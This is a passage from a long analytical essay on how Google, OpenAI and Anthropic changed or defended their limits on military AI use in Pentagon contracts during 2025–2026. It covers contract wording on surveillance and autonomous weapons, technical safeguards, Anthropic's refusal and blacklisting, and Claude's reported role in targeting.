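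Google would also struggle to detect a breach. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would get only API access, meaning it could send requests to the model but would not receive the model itself. Turner thinks this probably means Google servers inside a closed military network, where the company cannot see the requests. He is guessing about the setup, but highly classified networks are normally cut off from commercial ones.

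In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google did withdraw from one military project, a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* attributes this account to a Bloomberg report published the day Google signed the classified agreement.

### Why the staff lost the second time

DeepMind staff had tried for two months to prevent the deal. Turner organized a petition in which about 250 employees asked Dean to oppose the deal, and wrote a 25-page proposal with binding contract terms and an internal review body. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner says they never did, and that managers assured him Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. This is one participant's account, but Google did sign, and the reported terms contain nothing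 like his proposal.

More than 560 employees had signed a letter against classified work by the time news of the deal broke, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. About 1,000 had signed by early May, and staff also signed joint letters with workers at other companies. Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that DeepMind workers in Britain then voted to unionize.

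Turner resigned, as did René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who said that Google's management had lost its moral compass. Collins (2026) covered Mayrhofer's departure in June in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported in October that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had also quit over military contracts. Dean left in August, in a reshuffle that also moved Hassabis from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, but no public evidence shows that the Pentagon deal prompted either change.

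Employees had less leverage than in 2018. A former engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists employees had relied on to organize. Google could now also cite competitors that had accepted the same terms, and Anthropic, which had refused them and been labeled a supply chain risk.

The earlier protest still affected the negotiations. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract in 2018 and might do so again. A company that has once kept a limit may therefore have to offer more to regain a customer's trust. This could help explain why Google accepted such permissive terms, although no source has directly connected them to the officials' doubts.

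### Convenience or a change of mind

Google may have kept its pledge only while it had little to lose by doing so. Even the $250 million a year it hoped to earn from Maven was less than 0.2% of its parent company's 2018 revenue of about $137 billion, and the contract was driving engineers away. By April 2026, refusing the Pentagon's terms carried a serious risk. The department had given its AI suppliers until July to accept "any lawful use" language, and it had shown in its treatment of Anthropic that it was willing to punish a refusal.

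Google deleted the prohibitions almost a year before the Pentagon made that demand, so the threat cannot have caused the 2025 revision. A contract worth up to $200 million was also not large for a company of Google's size. If business interests drove the change, Google was probably thinking of the wider government market, which would have been difficult to pursue under the old rule.

Hassabis says the revision came because the world changed. Since 2018, Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model weeks before the revision. Google's withdrawal from the drone competition is also consistent with a sincere change of mind, because the company gave up a chance to earn substantial money even though its published principles no longer required it to.

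But Hassabis's reasons support a much smaller revision than the one Google made. The 2018 Principles already allowed cybersecurity work, and nothing in them ruled out defenses against biological attack. He could have kept a ban on the autonomous weapons he says he opposes. A foreign threat also does little to justify dropping the surveillance promise. If many suppliers can provide the technology, as his point about widely available models implies, Google's refusal would prevent less harm, but the military would also need Google less.

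The security argument is a plausible reason for Google to have wanted more defense work, but it does not explain why the company settled for non-binding language on the two uses it had once ruled out. A better explanation is what Google stood to lose by refusing.

Records of the negotiations would better show whether Google changed its view or yielded to pressure. If it pressed for binding limits and gave them up only after the Pentagon threatened it, it still held its old view and yielded. If it never asked for limits, either its view had changed or it did not think they were worth a dispute. Internal papers from before February 2025 might show which, depending on whether they discuss security threats or sales. Google's future choices will also help. If it revised its rules to defend democracies, it would turn down profitable work for authoritarian militaries, and if it merely gave in, it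 would ask for its limits back once it could safely refuse.

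## OpenAI: from a ban on military use to classified work

Like Google, OpenAI began loosening its limits on military work well before any government threatened it. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed that OpenAI had dropped the military example without announcing it when it rewrote the page. The new policy still banned using the service to harm people and gave developing or using weapons as an example.

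OpenAI said it wanted the policy to be clearer and easier to apply. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, then explained more specifically that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix would not say whether the new rule on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, thought the change let OpenAI support military operations as long as the work did not directly involve developing weapons, "narrowly defined". An army could presumably use ChatGPT to plan its supplies but not to design a missile.

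The old ban may have been weaker in practice than its wording suggested. In 2023, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban. OpenAI employees have said that the Pentagon was already using the company's models through Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology and sold access to it under its own policies, so OpenAI's ban did not apply.

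### Drones, prototypes and ChatGPT for the Pentagon

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of military drones and software. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), the companies would start with anti-drone systems and train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data to help "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats". This work is defensive and could save lives. But Felix had said in January that the policy also barred the military from using OpenAI's technology to destroy property. If responding to a drone includes shooting it down, OpenAI was already reading its rule narrowly.

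The Pentagon announced its $200 million contract with OpenAI in June 2025, a month before it presented the four labs' awards together. An OpenAI official said that every use still had to comply with the company's policies, "which prohibit its use for the development or use of weapons". That amount was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at the start, according to Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). Even the ceiling was only 2% of OpenAI's claimed annual revenue of $10 billion, so the company could have turned the contract down without much financial harm. It probably hoped for larger contracts later, since it used the occasion to launch a government sales program.

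On February 9, 2026, OpenAI said it was bringing a custom ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) argued that the people defending the country should have the best tools available. The company had not yet agreed to classified work because, it later said, its safeguards had not been ready.

That changed on February 27. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly backed Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms hours before he announced OpenAI's own deal. Between his two statements, the administration cut Anthropic off. Altman later admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed".

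### Three red lines and the clauses behind them

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, named three red lines. The Pentagon could not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two were close to Anthropic's limits, and OpenAI claimed its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's.

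OpenAI also published two paragraphs of the contract, which are narrower than the red lines. The first allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". If none of these requires human control, the restriction does not apply.

The main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not clearly require it. Under the directive, commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes that the directive never defines "appropriate", that the US government calls it "a flexible term", and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time.

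The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same gap. It covers only decisions that law or policy already requires a human to approve, so the Pentagon could automate any others.

On surveillance, the contract barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked what "unconstrained" meant and who would decide. It called such terms "weasel words", which let the government publicly commit to a limit while keeping its flexibility in practice. Almost any internal rule, such as requiring a supervisor's approval, might count as a constraint.

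The government seems to have read the contract much as its critics did. A State Department official wrote that the contract permitted "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon's Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

### Why purchased data matters

US agencies can buy Americans' location histories and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency has bought location data this way, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved. The government considers such purchases lawful, though a person might reasonably call them mass surveillance, so they are a good test of what limits a contract adds to those already in the law.

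| Contract wording | Analyzing purchased data, which is lawful now | A practice that is illegal now but later becomes lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Allowed | Allowed once the law changes |
| Any use that is lawful under today's rules | Allowed | Still barred |
| No surveillance of Americans, lawful or not | Barred | Still barred |

Anthropic wanted a limit of the last kind. OpenAI said it had the second kind, because its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", which would hold the Pentagon to current standards even if the rules changed. That protection would be valuable, since a president can amend an executive order and the Pentagon its own directives without asking Congress, but it would not restrict the use of purchased data.

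It is also doubtful that the contract freezes the law at all. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026), a legal analysis, argues from 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that "lawful purposes" means lawful when the customer acts, not when the parties sign. The published text dates Directive 3000.09 to January 25, 2023, but only in a sentence about testing weapons before deployment. It gives no date for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control. Lawfare noted that without the full agreement, the public cannot tell how the freeze would work. The agreement may contain a clause that settles this, but OpenAI has not published one.

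OpenAI's account of the law was unreliable on this point. When asked whether the Pentagon could analyze commercially available data at scale under the contract, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cited a declassified 2022 intelligence report that described the government, including the Pentagon, collecting this kind of data. If OpenAI negotiated on Mulligan's understanding, it may have thought the word "lawful" ruled out more than it did.

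### The March amendment

After a weekend of criticism, Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for research and engineering, and asked to rework the contract. On March 2, OpenAI published two sentences added to the contract. Under the first, consistent with applicable laws, nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

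This was a real improvement. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first version mentioned only "private information", which would have left the Pentagon free to use data bought from brokers. The amended contract probably restricts surveillance more than the law does, because the second sentence expressly covers purchased data, including data the Pentagon may lawfully buy. The Pentagon might still argue that "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal, but that reading would be hard to reconcile with the second sentence.

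Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Intelligence agencies have long claimed a right to collect Americans' communications incidentally while targeting foreigners. An analyst could have a model search bulk phone-location data for a foreign suspect, and the model would also process many Americans' movements. A former Pentagon official who had worked on AI told The Intercept that the qualification was a "get out of jail free card". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army who co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, doubted that the Pentagon would even describe compiling files on citizens from government and commercial databases as "surveillance". The published sentences also don't specify whether "identifiable" covers records without names, which an AI system could often match to individuals.

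OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The company has not quoted a clause containing this promise, and Carson did not believe there was one. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place", so the exclusion may be temporary.

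The amendment's legal status was also uncertain at first. Axios reported on March 3 that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it.

### Safeguards outside the wording

OpenAI's better argument is that it would keep control of the system itself, so it does not have to rely on the wording. It said other labs had weakened their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI's models would run only in the cloud, behind a "safety stack" that the company operates and updates. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that check how people use a model. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved.

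Cloud-only deployment makes it difficult to build a drone that chooses targets after losing its radio link, because the drone would need a model on board and OpenAI said it would not supply one. But a weapon with a working connection could in principle take instructions from a model in a data center. A model can also contribute to an attack long before anyone launches a weapon. In March the Wall Street Journal reported, as Biddle recounts, that US forces had used Claude for "target identification" in the war with Iran. The cloud restriction would not prevent OpenAI's models from doing similar work, and neither would the company's red lines, as long as a human gave the order.

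The safety stack could be a stronger limit, because OpenAI could block a request without proving a breach to a judge. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government procurement, suggests that control over the cloud and the safeguards may restrict the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's limits also depended on someone noticing a violation.

This safeguard works only if OpenAI may block lawful uses. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, but the clauses it published allow the Pentagon to use its technology for all lawful purposes and do not mention that discretion. If a classifier stopped an analyst from examining a lawfully purchased database, the Pentagon could complain that it was not getting what it had paid for. Altman reportedly told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the department used the technology, which suggests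 that OpenAI might lose such a dispute.

Classifiers also have limited information. A request to find patterns in a table of phone coordinates looks much the same whether the phones belong to soldiers abroad or protesters in Chicago. OpenAI's cleared staff could ask where a table came from, but the Pentagon has over two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, so the staff could examine only a small part of the work.

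### Enforcement and dissent

OpenAI said it "could terminate" the contract if the government broke it, though it did not expect to have to. Duffy, in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, finds this hard to take seriously. She accepts that OpenAI's technical limits are "not insignificant", but argues that its only way to force the government to comply is to leave the contract. Anthropic had assumed it could leave too, and had even offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

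*What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (Washington Technology, 2026) partly answers Duffy. OpenAI normally could not sue the government for violating someone else's Fourth Amendment rights. But when the contract repeats the government's legal duties, a violation may also breach the contract and give OpenAI remedies of its own. A clause that only restates the law can therefore give the company some power, provided it learns of the violation and is willing to challenge its customer.

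OpenAI told the administration that Anthropic should not receive the label, and Altman said that it set a dangerous precedent. The company also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and presented its own deal partly as an attempt to calm the dispute. Altman conceded that the result "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Some staff were not persuaded, including Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work and resigned in early March. She said AI had a role in national security, but that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they had received.

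### What the contract papers show

For six months the public saw little of the contract beyond the excerpts OpenAI released. Mulligan had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, then told a critic she was not "obligated to share contract language with you". Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who analyzed the Defense Production Act threat, called it "bizarre" to ask for trust in a contract that nobody could read.

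The papers that The Intercept obtained in September 2026 include an amended OpenAI contract dated February 27. It allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The engineers are to help government employees there set up and use the system. OpenAI had presented its cleared staff as a safeguard, but staff whose job is to make the system useful to a commander may find it awkward to police that commander too.

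The contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. It might give OpenAI the discretion over safeguards that the company describes, or it might give the Pentagon the final decision. Biddle found no such section in the documents released for Google and xAI, though the government had not yet released those companies' agreements on classified work.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". That version is numbered P00003, and a separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government signed an amendment with the same number on February 6, three weeks before the classified deal.

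OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the language and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and no document it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon now also says it was a draft.

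If OpenAI's account is right, it refused to weaken a safeguard and still got the contract, which is somewhat to its credit. If the clause was in the signed version, OpenAI promised the Pentagon a more compliant model shortly before telling the public that it would never remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. The evidence does not show which happened, but either way the Pentagon saw the model's refusals as a problem to reduce.

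The public can now read the two paragraphs from February, the two sentences from March and the unredacted parts of the released papers. The full classified agreement and the oversight section are not public, nor is any clause that would hold the agreement to the law as of a certain date, exclude the NSA or let OpenAI block a lawful use.

Meanwhile, the work has expanded. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* that on September 1 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. A week later OpenAI repeated that its signed agreement reflected all three red lines. Its statement did not mention the general ban on developing or using weapons, which the company had said in June 2025 still applied to its Pentagon work. In under three years, OpenAI had narrowed its stated limit on military work from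 all warfare to weapons, and then to directing autonomous weapons.

### The same limits in another form?

OpenAI gave up the main point of the limit Anthropic wanted on autonomous weapons, which was a ban that applied regardless of Pentagon policy. The ban OpenAI accepted depends on that policy. The cloud restriction makes up for this only in the case of weapons that must work without a connection.

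OpenAI kept more of its limit on surveillance. The March wording appears to bar surveillance using purchased data, the most important lawful use that the first version allowed. But the change came after public criticism, which suggests that OpenAI could have asked for more before it signed. The exception for unintentional surveillance is still large.

OpenAI also gave up most of its legal power to enforce the limits and replaced it with technical control. A filter that works every day may prevent more harm than a clause that a company would hardly dare to enforce in court. But outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI is entitled to use the filter against a lawful order, and the published text suggests it is not. Until the oversight section becomes public, the claim that OpenAI's agreement protects more than Anthropic's depends mainly on OpenAI's own account.

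The agreement also made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic, whatever Altman intended, because it gave the Pentagon a second supplier. According to Axios, the Pentagon began working on an alternative with OpenAI while its talks with Anthropic were failing.

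## Anthropic's refusal to allow "all lawful uses"

OpenAI stood ready to replace Anthropic as a supplier, though Anthropic had gone further into military work than any other safety-first lab. It was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks. In February 2026 Anthropic refused a contract term that its rivals accepted, and the administration tried to cut it off from the entire federal government and from the military's contractors. Anthropic kept its limit on military use under an open threat of punishment, which neither Google nor OpenAI is known to have done. But that limit was much narrower than the one it had started with, and Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon observed it.

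### How Anthropic became a military supplier

Anthropic was a willing defense contractor. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States" and other democracies. This fits the company's founding argument, since someone who wants careful developers at the frontier may also want democracies there.

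Anthropic says it has supported American forces since June 2024. That November, it partnered with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Both partners already had security approvals for government work, so Anthropic could reach these agencies before it had its own approvals.

Anthropic then built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that can, for instance, analyze Top Secret documents. The Pentagon began using them in March 2025, and Anthropic announced them in June. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August it agreed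 to offer Claude Gov to Congress, the courts and civilian agencies.

Anthropic loosened its rules for these customers. A later ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026, the military version of the usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

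Claude Gov's technical safeguards were also looser than those on the commercial version of Claude, where Anthropic runs filters that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so its two remaining limits were purely contractual. OpenAI's complaint about labs that relied mainly on usage policies applied fairly well to Anthropic.

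### What the red lines excluded

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop all but its two red lines, which still allowed a great deal of military work.

| Use of Claude | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| Lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence | Allowed |
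| Operational planning and simulation | Allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed |
| Suggesting targets for a human to approve | Allowed |
| Partly autonomous weapons | Allowed |
| Weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved | Excluded until the technology is reliable and proper safeguards exist |
| Mass surveillance of Americans, even with lawfully purchased data | Excluded |

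Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them and would put troops and civilians at risk. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but said it had not accepted the offer. In principle, this objection could stop applying as the models improved.

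He objected more fundamentally to mass surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values. He said that where it was legal, the law had not caught up with AI. A powerful model could combine the records that agencies already buy into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and better models would make that problem worse. Anthropic also had a technical worry that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

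Both limits are open to interpretation. Amodei's statement does not specify how many people the government must watch before surveillance counts as "mass", or how closely a human must examine a target before a weapon stops being "fully" autonomous.

### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" directive on January 9, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The directive made the Pentagon's negotiating position a rule for the whole department, which probably left Michael less room to make an exception.

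On January 15, Amodei explained his proposed limits in an email. He wrote that they came from what Anthropic knew about its models' failures, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

Meanwhile, both sides argued their case in public. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies in a January essay, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times on February 12. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael both complained in their emails about the "noise" around the talks.

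A dispute over Venezuela made matters worse. Axios reported in February that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured President Nicolás Maduro. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The district court's summary of his account does not name the operation, but it was probably the Venezuela raid.

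Michael took the question as a sign of hostility. It is unclear whether the executive was concerned about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else, and Michael did not point to anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use, and Michael wrote that the existing terms clearly allowed it. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether a supplier could ask such questions and still be trustworthy, not about the red lines.

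Amodei met Hegseth on February 24, the same day Anthropic published a new RSP without its pause pledge. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses", and threatened to label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. He said the label would bar Anthropic from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency.

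### The refusal and the response

Amodei refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was not walking away from the negotiations. Amodei said he still wanted to supply the military, but with the two limits in place.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted his order that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that shortly after the deadline passed, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations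 and announced the supply chain risk label. He also said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

Hegseth's order, read literally, would have stopped a company that made boots for the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position and that it would challenge the label in court.

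Hegseth had announced the label before his staff wrote the case for it, a four-page memorandum by Michael dated March 2. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then when it asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions, then with its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and finally with the executive's question about an operation. None of these complaints concerned a fault in Claude, although Michael also warned of hidden biases and backdoors. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received his letter the next day.

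The formal label was much narrower than his post. It excluded Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or through a contractor, but did not stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected. Courts have since disagreed about whether the label was lawful.

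Even then the two sides kept negotiating. On the morning of March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The same day, The Information published a message Amodei had written to his staff on February 27. In it, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), suggested that the government was punishing Anthropic for not giving Trump "dictator-like praise". On March 5, Amodei apologized for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views. The leak may have ended any chance of an agreement.

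On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by September 1. Amodei offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition took.

### The Pentagon's objection

The Pentagon said it did not want to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but it objected to a supplier making that decision. It said publicly that it would not "let ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions." The law already limits what the military may do, and commanders answer to elected officials, while nobody elected Anthropic's executives.

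The best practical support for this position is Michael's account of a meeting on December 4. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. A commander under attack could hardly wait for a software company to answer the phone, and a company that can grant or refuse an exception has some control over an operation, even if Anthropic's leaders may have meant the offer as flexibility. Anthropic says it proposed contract language that disclaimed any such role. The offer of exceptions also suggests that its red lines were less absolute than the name implies.

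Government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A soldier could not easily work around a refusal during a mission. However, the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to Anthropic, its government customers had otherwise given only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

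Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war was much weaker. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. But the objection to a veto does not depend on the sabotage claim, because a contractual limit can constrain a customer who intends to obey it even if the supplier cannot shut the model down.

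If the Pentagon did not want the excluded uses, it would have lost little in the short term by accepting the limits, as it had in practice since March 2025. Anthropic would likewise have lost little by dropping them. Both were evidently thinking about later decisions. Anthropic had reason to want more than a statement of present intentions, because a future Pentagon could change its policy on autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can already lawfully buy data on Americans. The Pentagon had reason to fear that if it made an exception for one supplier, others would ask for exceptions too.

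### Claude in the Iran war

The military was still using Claude when the war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced the label. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which relied on Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets and match weapons to them.

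That day a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Amnesty International reported that it killed more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk. In June the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

In a June 2026 interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what part Claude had played. But he said the use would not have violated Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision".

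This is a correct reading of the red lines. Anthropic excluded weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and it allowed Claude to propose targets to an officer. But Amodei also said he thought the military had followed the principle that a human decides in this case. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. Anthropic had already told the court that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

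The campaign's speed, a thousand targets in 24 hours or one every 86 seconds on average, raises a harder problem for the red line. Many officers work at once, and planners may have chosen some targets long before, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on a single strike. Still, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute warned that at such speeds human approval could become little more than a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, also feared that adding Claude would weaken human judgment.

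Anthropic's argument about reliability also applies when a human approves the targets. A model that is too error-prone to fire a weapon may also be too error-prone to recommend targets to a hurried officer who usually accepts its suggestions. Anthropic's weapons restriction rules out only uses with no human involved, so it would not have kept Claude out of the kind of targeting the military was actually doing.

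### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The direct loss to Anthropic was small. The $200 million agreement would have brought in at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of the company's annualized revenue. That figure, which projects recent sales over a full year, was roughly $14 billion in February 2026, according to Particle News.

Anthropic had expected government work to grow quickly. Its recurring revenue from the public sector had quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026, and it was forecasting several hundred million dollars for 2026 and billions within five years. After February 27, the Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced they were ending all use of Claude. The General Services Administration, which runs purchasing for much of the government, removed Claude from its AI platform, and a national nuclear laboratory shut it down.

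Private customers worried that doing business with Anthropic could hurt them too, and more than 100 contacted the company. Some ended contracts, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars were delayed. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor who said ten of his firm's start-ups had backed away from using Claude for defense work. 1789 Capital, a venture firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

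The largest estimate came from Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, who said in a court statement that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue "by multiple billions of dollars" (The Standard, *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*). A few days earlier, Amodei had assured customers that the label hardly affected them. The two statements are compatible, because Amodei was describing the label's legal scope, while Rao was allowing for customers who interpreted Hegseth's threat as broadly as possible. But Anthropic also had a reason to stress the possible damage, because it was asking a judge for urgent relief.

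Anthropic's business did not collapse as feared. By the time the company confidentially filed for a stock-market listing, its annualized revenue had reached $47 billion. Investors had also just put in $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion, many times the investment 1789 Capital had withdrawn. Some customers left because of the refusal and others may have chosen Claude because of it, but there is no way to tell from total revenue how many did either. Anthropic might have grown faster without the dispute.

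Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Anthropic's later growth could seem to support him, but its executives could not have counted on that growth in February. They faced a threat to cut Anthropic off from every company that worked with the military, and the court injunction that limited the damage came only in March. Amodei says Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That decision pleased the government, so it is better evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue than that it will resist government pressure.

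Anthropic lists the dispute as a continuing risk in its stock-market filing. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes the company's warning that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the label. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports further warnings in the filing that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protection, and that Anthropic's reputation could suffer however the lawsuits end. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026) reports a broader warning that the company's views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list possible harms in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings don't measure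 what Anthropic has already lost.

### What removal cost the Pentagon

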